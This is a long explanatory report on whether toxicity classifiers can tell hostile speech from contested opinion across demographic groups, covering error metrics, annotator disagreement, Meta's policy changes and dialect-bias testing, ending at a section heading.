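# Whether toxicity classifiers can tell hostile speech from contested opinion across demographic groups

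## How automated moderation works and how its errors are counted

Content moderation means deciding which posts a website publishes, hides or removes. On large platforms, software does much of this work. The usual tool for written abuse is a toxicity classifier, a model that scores how likely readers are to find a text abusive or rude. Platforms use these classifiers to catch hostile speech, which attacks, threatens or demeans a person or group. Hate speech is hostile speech aimed at people because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sex.

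Much permitted speech is also angry and uses the same words about the same groups as hostile speech. A contested opinion is a view on a disputed public question that some readers find offensive and others find legitimate. Such opinions are common in arguments about immigration, policing, religion and gender. A classifier may mistake a contested opinion for an attack, or miss an attack that is phrased as an opinion. It may also make either mistake more often for some groups than for others.

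Platforms automated moderation in stages. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, an essay by York and McSherry (2026) for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, notes that in 2017 Facebook still called its use of AI against extremist posts "fairly recent". A year later Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the Islamic State and Al Qaeda material Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99 per cent before any human saw it. The pandemic reduced the number of human moderators in 2020, and platforms kept the software that took over their work. York and McSherry think automated moderation has damaged free expression, though they grant that it can spare badly paid people from looking at horrific material. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Meta was about to cut back its outside moderators and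 had begun testing enforcement tools built on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. Meta (2026) promised that the new tools would make "fewer over-enforcement mistakes".

### From comment to decision

Suppose a reader comments under a newspaper article, "Anyone who still backs this policy is an idiot." The site's software sends the text to a classifier, which returns a score between 0 and 1, say 0.84. The site flags any text that scores above a threshold it has set. The product guide for Coral, a commenting system for news publishers, gives a default threshold of 0.8, and Coral's plugin warns the writer and rejects a comment that scores higher. A site with a threshold of 0.9 would publish the same comment immediately.

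The plugin gets its scores from Perspective API, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. Rieder and Skop (2021) explain in *The fabrics of machine moderation* that a Perspective score stands for how likely a reader is to perceive a comment as toxic. The score of 0.84 therefore does not measure how severe the comment is. A mild insult that nearly everyone finds rude can score higher than a veiled death threat that only some readers recognise.

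Each site decides what to do with a flagged comment, and removal is only the most severe option. A site can also make the comment less visible. The commenting system Disqus tags flagged comments for moderators. The Spanish newspaper El País alerts commenters before they post, and Jigsaw's browser extension Tune let readers choose how much toxicity they wanted to see. At the New York Times, software ranks comments by score so that editors can deal with the safest ones in bulk. Some evidence supports alerting commenters, although it comes from the seller. Jigsaw (2021) reported a controlled study with the newspaper publisher McClatchy in which 40 per cent of users changed their comment after a warning. Not every edit improves a comment, however. Among commenters who edited their words on the OpenWeb platform, 44.7 per cent removed or replaced offensive words, 7.6 per cent rewrote the whole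 comment, and nearly half did something else.

Jigsaw's research project Conversation AI told early users not to automate moderation because "the models make too many errors". Yet Jigsaw's own 2021 announcement presented the gaming platform FACEIT as a success. FACEIT used the toxicity score to warn and ban players, and brought in a human moderator on appeal. A wrong flag there could lose a player their account, while at the New York Times it takes up a few seconds of an editor's time.

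### Four kinds of classifier

Perspective is a supervised scorer, trained on examples people had labelled. For its main English model, Jigsaw had at least ten crowd workers rate each comment on a scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", merged their ratings into one label, and trained a neural network to predict the label from the words. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes that model's replacement, a single model for many languages that works on raw characters and beat strong baselines on tests that included mixed languages and disguised spellings. Perspective scores each comment without considering who is speaking, to whom, or in reply to what, so "you people are all the same" gets the same score whether it is a taunt or a joke between friends.

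A moderation endpoint is a classifier with fixed categories that a company offers over the internet. OpenAI's is free and has thirteen categories, including harassment, hate and a threatening version of each. For every text, it returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category. Customers can set their own thresholds on the scores but cannot change the categories, which class abuse aimed at a race as hate and abuse aimed at chess players as harassment. OpenAI's guide *Moderation* tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions, and adds that they may need to reset their thresholds as the company upgrades the model.

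A supervised scorer, or an endpoint built the same way, learns the written rule only through the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says the traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". Guard models, which developers train specifically for safety decisions, can take the policy as an input. Gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a text, and produces a verdict along with the reasoning that led to it. A forum that wants to allow fierce criticism of a religion but forbid attacks on its believers can write that rule into the policy and revise it later without retraining the model. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a much smaller model of this type, in which an operator can turn the reasoning before the verdict on or off.

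OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform its reasoning model, gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning over every post is slow and expensive. In some domains, OpenAI therefore runs a small, fast classifier first and passes only the texts that classifier flags to a reasoning model, so any abuse the classifier misses never reaches the reasoning model.

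The last kind needs no special training. An operator gives a general language model the policy and a post and asks for a verdict. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested this with the rules of the social network Bluesky, starting with 242 words of label descriptions and expanding to a policy of about 3,000 words. Detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and brought their verdicts closer to those of human annotators. However, Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators apply to rude, intolerant or threatening posts, so the details came from the vendor that automates its labels for sexual, graphic and self-harm content. The improvement may therefore not carry over to hostile speech.

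Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that a policy in a prompt cannot fully control what a model does, and the Bluesky experiment supports this. Two models given the same policy often disagreed about rudeness. Gemma 4 would label a post rude, citing the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 would allow it, citing the exceptions. Two conscientious human moderators might disagree in the same way.

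### Why a closing service still matters

Perspective grew out of work with Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, and a meeting between Jigsaw's researchers and women whom the Gamergate harassment campaign had targeted. By February 2021 it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* gives a later figure of almost two billion uses a day, by more than 1,000 partners in 18 languages. Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites falling demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with moving to another.

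Much of the published evidence about classifiers and demographic groups nonetheless comes from Perspective. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 tested it against other classifiers or benchmarks, 61 used it to grade language models, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter language models' training text, and 18 were general critiques. Lucy Vasserman, Perspective's lead engineer, recalled in an interview excerpted by OODA Loop that companies would ask for scores on "millions or billions of pieces of text" within a day or a week.

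Researchers trained models on Perspective's labels and then graded them with Perspective, so models that had learned its errors scored well for repeating them. Developers who used it to filter training text also removed a disproportionate share of text containing the dialects and identity terms it wrongly flagged. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets and so reflects the same concept of toxicity. Perspective's influence on all these systems will remain after the service is switched off.

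Hartmann and colleagues reasonably caution that Perspective's many documented faults do not show that it was worse than its closed competitors. Jigsaw published datasets, documentation and its own bias tests, while those competitors offer no comparable evidence.

### Counting the errors

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 comments break a site's rule and 900 do not. A classifier flags 125 of the 1,000. The table, known as a confusion matrix, compares the classifier's decisions with the correct answers.

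| | Flagged | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Allowed by the rule | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The 45 allowed comments that the system flagged are false positives, and the 20 forbidden ones that it left up are false negatives. Each kind of error has its own rate, and the denominators matter:

- False-positive rate, the share of all permitted comments that the system flags: 45 / 900 = 5 per cent.
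- False-negative rate, the share of all forbidden comments that it misses: 20 / 100 = 20 per cent.
- Precision, the share of flagged comments that really break the rule: 80 / 125 = 64 per cent.

The system wrongly flags only one permitted comment in twenty, but more than a third of its flags are wrong. A company that wants to look good will quote the first figure. Overall accuracy is even less useful, because a system that flagged nothing would get 900 of the 1,000 comments right, compared with 935 for this one.

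All these rates change when the site changes its threshold. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of abuse caught against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen forbidden comment scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted one, with ties counting half. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table gives a rough estimate of this area, based on 100 × 900 = 90,000 possible pairs. The system flagged only the forbidden comment in 80 × 855 = 68,400 of them and only the permitted one in 20 × 45 = 900, and the other 20,700 are ties. The area is therefore (68,400 + 10,350) / 90,000 = 0.875. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports areas of 0.790 for hate and 0.832 for harassment, but these are under a different curve, which plots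 precision against the share of abuse caught. That area depends on how common abuse is in the test set, so it shouldn't be compared with an ROC area.

Majumdar and colleagues report results for 1,000 random Bluesky posts, of which human annotators judged 2.7 per cent unsafe. Bluesky's own moderation system had perfect precision, meaning that every post it flagged was a violation, but it missed 88 per cent of violations. Google's Gemini 3.5, prompted with the full policy, missed 33 per cent, and 45 per cent of its flags were wrong. Because violations were rare, those wrong flags affected only about 15 of some 970 permitted posts, a false-positive rate near 1.5 per cent. Gemini scored 0.60 and Bluesky's system 0.22 on F1, which combines precision with the share of violations caught and is low if either is low.

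Llama Guard, a specialised guard model, scored an F1 of 0.14, while the general model it was built on scored 0.44. In OpenAI's tests, however, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, also a specialised model, scored two to three points higher than its base model on two moderation benchmarks. The Bluesky sample has only about 27 violations, so a single one shifts the miss rate by almost four points. Those violations include pornography and self-harm as well as abuse. The results also do not show whose posts the systems got wrong.

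### Two ways to wrong a group, and what "reliable" has to mean

The totals in the invented table could stay the same even if error rates differed widely between groups. If speakers of one dialect wrote 200 of the 900 permitted comments, and the system wrongly flagged 20 of theirs and 25 of the other 700, their false-positive rate would be 10 per cent and everyone else's would be under 4 per cent. If 30 of the 100 forbidden comments attacked one religious minority, and the system missed 12 of those and 8 of the other 70, it would miss 40 per cent of the abuse aimed at that minority and 11 per cent of other abuse.

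The dialect speakers are a speaker group, the group a text's author belongs to, while the religious minority is a target group, the group a text is about. A platform harms speaker groups when it silences them too often and target groups when it protects them too rarely, and the same people can suffer both harms. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective over-flagged African American English (a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans) and the speech of LGBTQ people, as well as work showing that it under-detected hate against marginalised groups. Lowering the threshold would catch more of that hate but also remove more harmless speech by members of those groups.

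Documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta suggest a similar double failure in Arabic. According to EFF, algorithms meant to find terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time" and in many cases failed to detect hate speech. This figure is hard to interpret without its denominator. It most plausibly means that 77 per cent of deletions were wrong, a precision of 23 per cent. If it were a false-positive rate, Meta would have deleted about three quarters of all the harmless Arabic posts it checked.

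To reliably tell hostile speech from contested opinion, a classifier needs low overall rates of both false positives and false negatives. How low depends on what happens after a post is flagged, and the Santa Clara Principles, a set of moderation standards that EFF endorses, require only "sufficiently high confidence" before a company automates removal. Error rates must also be similar across groups, with false positives compared by speaker group and false negatives by target group. Similar rates are not enough by themselves, because flagging posts by coin toss would also produce them.

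Finally, a classifier's verdicts must not depend on the viewpoint a comment expresses. "Immigration should double" and "immigration should stop" should get the same verdict, and so should two equally vicious insults from opposite camps. The number of removals can still differ, because one camp may post more abuse than the other in a given place and month. Jigsaw adopted a version of this principle, which it called "topic neutrality", reasoning that people can discuss controversial subjects in good faith.

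Errors by viewpoint are also the hardest to count, because an error rate requires a right answer for every comment and readers disagree about contested opinions. If one annotator labels "immigration should stop" hateful and another labels it a policy preference, flagging it counts as an error only under the second label, so the same classifier will have different error rates depending on whose labels are used.

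## Writing the rule and labelling examples when people disagree

Before anyone can train or test a classifier, somebody has to decide what the site's rule forbids. A rule about abuse might forbid a rude manner, an attack on people, or a view about a disputed question. In the invented comments below, every writer wants less immigration, but the manner and the target change.

| Comment | Rude? | Attacks a group? |
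|---|---|---|
| "Immigration should stop for ten years." | No | No |
| "This immigration bill is a load of crap." | Yes | No |
| "Immigrants are, I'm sorry to say, less intelligent than we are." | No | Yes |
| "Immigrants are bloody vermin." | Yes | Yes |

A rule against rudeness removes the comments about the bill and about vermin but leaves up the calm insult about intelligence. A rule against attacks on groups removes the calm insult and the vermin comment but allows swearing at legislation. A rule against the view itself would remove all four comments, including the plain policy proposal. Few sites would write that last rule down, but a classifier can end up enforcing it if the people who labelled its training examples found the view offensive and marked comments expressing it as toxic.

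### Three definitions

According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that was "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive people out of a discussion. This definition is mostly about manner, mentions no group, and could cover both the insult about intelligence and the remark about the bill. A typical definition of hate speech is based on the target. It covers the insult if it counts immigrants as a protected group, but not the remark. Researchers have nonetheless used Perspective's toxicity score to measure both hate speech and political incivility. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on tweets by members of Congress in which the score, at its best threshold, reached an F1 of only 0.33 against human judgements of incivility.

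The instructions Jigsaw gave its annotators did not match the public definition either. The public definition required a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues point out that annotators could apply either test alone. The remark about the bill is rude but unlikely to make anyone leave, so it is toxic only under the annotators' version. A more serious problem is that "Immigration should stop for ten years" also counts as toxic under that version if an annotator expects it to drive immigrants out of the discussion. The public definition excludes that comment because its manner is civil, but the annotators' version allows a contested opinion to be labelled toxic for its content.

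Annotators were also poorly placed to predict whether a comment would drive readers away, because that depends on the readers. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which hiding toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media, so some users evidently stay because of the hostility.

Meta's *Hateful Conduct*, the policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, forbids direct attacks on people because of protected characteristics and generally permits attacks on "concepts or institutions". It divides attacks into two tiers. Immigrants as such are protected only from the top tier, which includes comparisons to animals, accusations of murder or terrorism, and slurs. The lower tier, which includes insults about intelligence, covers attacks based on race, religion, national origin and similar traits, but not immigration status. A moderator who follows the text should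 therefore remove "Immigrants are bloody vermin" and the claim that Mexicans are less intelligent, but leave up the same claim about immigrants.

On 7 January 2025 Meta renamed its Hate Speech policy and rewrote much of it. It also cut back automated detection of less severe violations. The rewrite deleted bans on denying that a protected group exists and on comparing women to household objects, and it removed "I hate" and "I despise" from the list of forbidden expressions of contempt. The old policy let people call for excluding a sex from health and support groups, and the new one extends this to bathrooms, sports and some schools. The new policy also permits arguments for keeping a gender out of military, police and teaching jobs.

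Another change permits "allegations of mental illness or abnormality" based on gender or sexual orientation, which Meta justifies by pointing to political and religious debate. "Gay people are mentally ill" therefore broke the rule on 6 January but not on 8 January, while "Catholics are mentally ill" broke it on both days. Meta had decided to treat the first insult as part of a contested opinion. Any classifier trained on examples labelled under the old rule was now wrong about comments like it.

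### A case that split the Oversight Board

In April 2025, the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, ruled on two posts about transgender people (*Gender Identity Debate Videos*, 2025). In a Facebook video, a woman confronts a transgender woman in a university's women's bathroom, and the caption calls the transgender woman a "male student who thinks he's a girl". An Instagram video shows a transgender girl winning a state championship race, and the caption names her and calls her a "boy who thinks he's a girl". Meta left both posts up, and the Board upheld that decision.

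Every member agreed that neither post broke the new Hateful Conduct policy, but they split over the old one. The majority held that denying a group's existence required a categorical claim, such as that nobody is transgender. These posts rejected the idea that gender identity, rather than biological sex, should decide who uses a women's bathroom or enters a girls' race, and the majority considered that an opinion, however offensive. The majority also found no call for exclusion, since the woman filming asked, "Do you think that's OK?", and nobody demanded that the athlete be disqualified.

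The minority thought the captions dismissed all transgender identity as a delusion. It argued that hate speech can be implied, and that these posts, read in context, called for excluding transgender women and girls from bathrooms, sport and society. The context included an account with a large following that the Board's research linked to harassment and threats against LGBTQ+ people.

Members also disagreed about harm. The majority thought Meta should remove speech on a matter of public debate only if it created a likely or imminent risk of violence or discrimination. It warned that removal sends people with such views to places where they meet only each other, and suggested that Meta could limit a post's reach instead. The minority saw an imminent risk, citing rising violence against transgender people, and thought only removal would be enough. It also objected to treating a teenage athlete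 as a "voluntary public figure", which meant she lost the protection against misgendering that Meta gives other minors.

The majority read the old rule's words more accurately, since a question is not literally a call to exclude anyone, but the minority described more realistically how insinuation works. A platform can choose either standard, but a classifier that scores only the caption can reliably apply only the majority's, because the minority relied on facts about the account.

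Some of the deciding facts did not appear in the words or the video. Meta told the Board that misgendering the woman in the bathroom would have broken its bullying rules if she had reported the post herself, though it would have kept both posts up anyway as newsworthy. Before January 2025, Meta had also given its moderators unpublished instructions to allow calls for exclusion from sports. An outside annotator with only the public rule would have marked such calls as violations, contrary to those instructions.

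A rule meant to be neutral can still favor one side through its wording. The Board also objected to the word "transgenderism" in the new policy because it implies that being transgender is an ideology. In a June 2025 update to its *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), Meta promised to consider other wording, but the policy still contained the word in late November 2026.

### From rule to labels

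Most developers, like Jigsaw, merge several people's labels for each comment into one, usually by majority vote, and train a model on the merged labels. They then test the model on other comments labelled in the same way. A fault in the labelling therefore affects both the training data and the test data, so the test score does not reveal it.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive labelling, where annotators apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it, from descriptive labelling, where they report what they personally find hateful or toxic. Descriptive labels suit a survey of opinion, but a platform enforcing a policy needs prescriptive labels, which *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also recommends. Röttger and colleagues complain that most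 datasets choose neither approach, so the labels reflect neither a consistent rule nor an interpretable range of views.

To show the difference, they randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The table gives the average agreement between annotators, along with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

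| What annotators received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| A question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Agreement of 73.9 per cent is only a little higher than chance would produce. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so a kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 67 per cent.

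The short definition did not help. Annotators who had it disagreed about much the same tweets as those who gave their personal feelings, presumably because they were also relying on their feelings. Perspective's annotators were in a similar position, with a brief definition and a toxicity scale. Detailed guidelines did help, and the ones used in practice are long. Röttger and colleagues mention a leaked set for Facebook moderators that ran to 300 pages.

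However, the experiment measured consistency, and twenty people can apply a bad rule consistently. It was also small and used ordinary tweets, whereas the Oversight Board picks hard cases. Röttger and colleagues accept that every guideline has gaps that annotators fill with their own judgement.

Rules also change, and a label of "hateful" alone does not show which part of the rule the annotator applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record the guideline behind each label. After a revision like Meta's, a company with such records could recheck only the comments labelled under the amended clauses.

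### Who does the labelling

When the rule is open to interpretation, the label depends on the annotator. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts contained swearing, five were in African American English and five were anti-Black. The participants also answered questionnaires about their beliefs.

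The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts. The correlation was −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation between people. Conservatives also gave lower racism ratings (−0.44), as did people who thought offensive speech should be free (−0.47), while those who thought hate speech does serious harm gave higher ones (0.53). Race mattered less than belief, with Black participants rating the anti-Black posts only slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5). The two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of the posts in African American English.

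Part of the result is close to circular, because people who share a post's outlook will naturally find it less objectionable. The scale of racist beliefs measures denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities, and one of the anti-Black posts reads, "Where is white history month?" But labels for contested opinions do depend on annotators' beliefs, and a developer who recruits annotators without asking what they believe will not know which outlook the labels reflect.

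A second study was closer to ordinary labelling practice: 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. The links between raters' beliefs and their ratings were weaker than in the first study but mostly in the same direction, and conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. Röttger and colleagues note that targeted prompts, such as telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect, can reduce this kind of bias but not eliminate it.

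Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores for the anti-Black posts with the racism ratings. The scores correlated at 0.29 with ratings by people high on the racist-beliefs scale and at 0.17 with ratings by people low on it. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, so there is only thin evidence that Perspective's scores reflect the first group's views.

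In *Hope vs. Hate*, Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025) compared labels from raters with different political affiliations. They had one Republican, one Democrat and one independent label each of 3,750 YouTube comments on LGBTQ+ stories from Fox News, CNN and MSNBC as positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ+ people, or as irrelevant. Agreement, measured by kappa for two raters, was 0.48 between Democrats and independents, 0.41 between Democrats and Republicans, and 0.40 between Republicans and independents. All three raters chose different labels for 11.3 per cent of comments.

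These labels measure attitude, not toxicity, and the partisan gap is smaller than it may look. Even the best-matched pair of groups disagreed a great deal. Since no comment had two raters from the same party, the study does not show how often two Republicans would have disagreed. Politics plainly matters, but it may explain less of the disagreement than ordinary differences between individuals.

Models trained on the labels reproduced the partisan pattern. Pofcher and colleagues trained a separate model on each group's labels and ran all three on 50,000 new comments from each channel. The Democratic and independent models agreed with each other at 0.67, while the Republican model agreed with each of them at 0.57. General language models that had not been given any of the labels also matched Republicans least. GPT-4o mini, for example, agreed with 59.6 per cent of Democrats' labels, 58.6 per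 cent of independents' and 55.2 per cent of Republicans'.

People can agree that a post is vile and still disagree about removing it. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post calling its targets "filthy animals" who should be punished. They varied whether the target differed from the attacker in ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation, but this made little difference to the responses. In every country, responses did depend on whether people valued free speech or protection from harm more highly. Support for action was comparatively low in the United States and much stronger in France, Brazil and South Africa. Annotators asked "Should this come down?" will therefore answer partly from their views on free speech as well as their reading of the post, and American answers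 will not represent those of people everywhere.

### What a majority vote removes

Suppose 100 comments use the same coded insult against a small religious minority. Ten people label each comment, and two of them belong to that minority. Both recognise the insult every time. Of the other eight, one knows the code and seven see nothing wrong. Every comment gets three votes for "attack" and seven against, so a majority vote labels all 100 "acceptable".

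A classifier trained on these labels learns to label the insult non-toxic, and it scores perfectly when tested on similar labels. The people insulted would say it misses all 100 comments. Hiring 100 annotators from the same pool would not help, because about 70 of them would still label the insult non-toxic.

Majority voting can also protect contested opinions. If two annotators in ten regard every call for lower immigration as hateful, the vote overrules them just as consistently, which is the right result for a site that permits such calls. A consistent minority may have knowledge the others lack, or it may hold stricter political views. Only the rule can settle which kind of minority the site should follow.

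In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) worked out how much dissent majority votes conceal in Jigsaw's public data, which has 1.8 million comments with four to ten raters each. They first had to separate real disagreement from carelessness, which they did using comments that some raters had unknowingly labelled twice. Where 55 to 60 per cent of raters had agreed on a comment, people contradicted themselves 29.1 per cent of the time. If each label has a probability p of departing from the rater's usual opinion, two labels by one person differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Setting that equal to 0.291 gives p = 0.176.

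If six raters in ten call a comment toxic, the share s of people whose settled opinion is "toxic" satisfies s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p = 0.6, where p is the chance that a rater's label differs from their settled opinion. This makes s about 0.65. Flagging the comment therefore goes against the settled opinion of about one person in three, and leaving it up goes against that of the other two.

Gordon and colleagues then graded classifiers against these settled individual opinions instead of the majority label. The best published model for the Jigsaw task had an ROC area of 0.95 on the ordinary test. Under the new grading, even a hypothetical classifier that predicted every majority label scored only 0.73, and a real model fell from 0.973 to 0.726. In a control task, identifying which meaning a word has in a sentence, the hypothetical classifier still scored 99.7 per cent accuracy, because people mostly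 agree on the answers.

The figure of 0.73 is a ceiling only for systems that return the majority's yes or no. A model that ranked comments by the share of people who object could score higher, since its scores would have fewer ties. In the same test, the perfect majority classifier agreed with 49 per cent of the settled individual judgements that a comment was toxic, and the rest came from people who were outvoted.

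This measures how often individual readers would disagree with a classifier's verdict, not how often the classifier misapplies a site's rule. A site may have good reason to overrule those readers. But a company that advertises a score of 0.95 is reporting agreement with a majority, and its users will experience performance much closer to 0.73.

### Remedies

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the operator choose whose judgement counts. Its model predicts how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The operator specifies a jury of twelve, for example six women and six men with equal numbers of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian members. The software repeatedly draws matching annotators, predicts their ratings and combines them into a verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

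The predictions are fairly good. On a scale from 0 to 4, they differed from individual annotators' real ratings by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. The ordinary classifier was least accurate for Black annotators, and for them the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only each annotator's demographic groups had an average error of 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about the individual, which is a reason not to speak of "the Black view" or "the conservative view" of a comment.

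Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators, most of them from Discord, to design juries, and could use 16 of the designs. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and the juries changed 14 per cent of verdicts. The study had no independent standard of correctness, so we can't tell whether the new verdicts were more accurate. The main benefit of a jury is that it makes visible the choice of whose judgments decide the label. That choice remains hard for contested opinions. Gordon and colleagues suggest seating more members of the group a comment concerns, which makes sense for a coded insult. But for a comment such as "Immigration should stop for ten years", the same policy could turn one side's objection into the verdict.

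A developer can also keep the target group's labels separate. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) built a model that identifies which group a text is about and predicts how members of that group would rate it. It predicted individual annotators' ratings 22 per cent better than their baseline. Separate labels are most useful for testing. In the example of the coded insult, a separate row of results for the religious minority would have exposed the failure without giving its members a veto over every comment that mentions them.

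Another option is to report likely disagreement and have people review the contested comments. *Venire* (2024) describes a system that predicts which comments will divide reviewers and sends them to a panel, and *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) also estimates annotator disagreement alongside toxicity. Disagreement is hard to predict. On a dataset with five ratings per comment, the *Venire* system separated divisive comments from the rest with 73 per cent accuracy when given the raters' identities and 70 per cent without them. It would therefore send the panel some comments that don't need it and leave some contested ones to a single reviewer. Even so, it roughly identifies the comments people disagree about, which a toxicity score alone cannot do.

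The newest remedy avoids most of the labelling by putting the rule into a language model's prompt, which suits a policy that changes overnight, as Meta's did. Röttger and colleagues' results suggest that detailed prompts are promising, but they tested people rather than models. The Bluesky experiment by Majumdar and colleagues suggests the same for models, although two models given the same policy still disagreed about rudeness. Where the policy doesn't cover a case, a model's output depends on its training, and Pofcher and colleagues' comparison suggests that the resulting judgments match some voters better than others. Whether a definition in the prompt also narrows gaps between target groups is a separate question. A prompt also can't supply facts that the operator leaves out, such as who reported the bathroom video.

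### Whether an error rate needs an agreed truth

A sceptic could argue that disagreement over labels makes error rates meaningless, because a false-positive rate of 5 per cent only means that the classifier disagreed with the labellers on 5 per cent of the examples they marked as non-toxic.

The usual reply to the sceptic is that a written rule supplies the correct label. A football referee can be wrong about offside even if half the crowd dislikes the offside rule. Similarly, we can count a classifier's false positives under a site's rule whether or not anyone agrees with it. The kappa of 0.78 shows that people with detailed guidelines can apply a rule they did not choose with fair consistency. This reply holds in most cases for prescriptive labels, but the sceptic is largely right about descriptive ones.

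A classifier can apply a rule accurately even if the rule is unfair. One that followed Meta's current policy perfectly would allow "Gay people are mentally ill" and flag "Catholics are mentally ill", with an error rate of zero for both groups. Anyone who objects to that result is objecting to Meta's policy, and improving the classifier would not resolve the objection.

The reply also fails when careful people who have read the rule still disagree, as the Oversight Board did over Meta's old policy. The honest course is then to report the false-positive rate as a range. Suppose trained reviewers agree that a rule permits 800 comments and forbids 100, but split evenly over another 100. The best guess is that the rule permits 50 of the disputed comments. The classifier flags 24 of the clearly permitted comments and 50 of the disputed ones. If all its decisions on the disputed comments are right,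 its false-positive rate is 24 / 850, or 2.8 per cent. If they are all wrong, the rate is 74 / 850, or 8.7 per cent.

Disputed comments will be more common for some groups and topics than for others, especially on subjects such as gender identity and immigration. False-positive rates will vary most on those subjects, depending on how the disputed comments are labelled. If one group's rate is 4 per cent and another's is 7, but different labels could move each by several percentage points, the difference may come from the labels rather than the classifier.

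## Testing whether a speaker's dialect or language raises the score

To check a classifier for dialect bias, testers gather comments written in two varieties of a language, such as standard American English and African American English (AAE), all of which the site's rule permits. They score both sets at the same threshold and compare the false-positive rates.

The comments can be real posts or matched pairs. Real posts show how people write, but the two groups may differ in subject, mood and swearing as well as dialect. Matched pairs express one message in both varieties, so the meaning stays the same if the translation is good. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) give a simple example in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*: Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 0.95, although "his ass" can just mean "him" in AAE. A news site using Coral's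 default threshold of 0.8 would reject only the second sentence.

### Guessing a writer's dialect

Twitter accounts don't usually state the owner's race or dialect, so researchers infer dialect from the words. Most use a model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues built in 2016. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) explain how it works in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. Blodgett's team matched tweets that carried a US location to census figures for the small area each came from, then found which words were associated with Black, white, Hispanic and Asian populations. The model estimates how much of a new tweet's language is associated with each population, and researchers usually count the tweet as African American English (AAE) if the Black share is at least 80 per cent. These tweets tend to have the spelling and grammar that linguists associate with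 AAE.

However, the model predicts a writer's race poorly. Many Black Americans write standard English online or switch between it and AAE, and some people who aren't Black copy AAE. In tweets from writers who had reported their race, Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between the model's AAE estimate and the writer being African American.

The model's estimates can also reflect features of a tweet other than dialect. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports that the model rated the tweet "Smh", a common abbreviation of "shaking my head", as 90 per cent AAE, and a tweet celebrating a college football title with the chant "Roll Tide Roll" as 97.5 per cent white.

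A more serious problem, which Davidson and colleagues acknowledge, is that the model may recognise AAE partly by swear words that annotators also treat as signs of abuse. A researcher who uses the model to find AAE tweets may then be selecting tweets that contain swear words, which classifiers will flag more often.

### The 2019 studies

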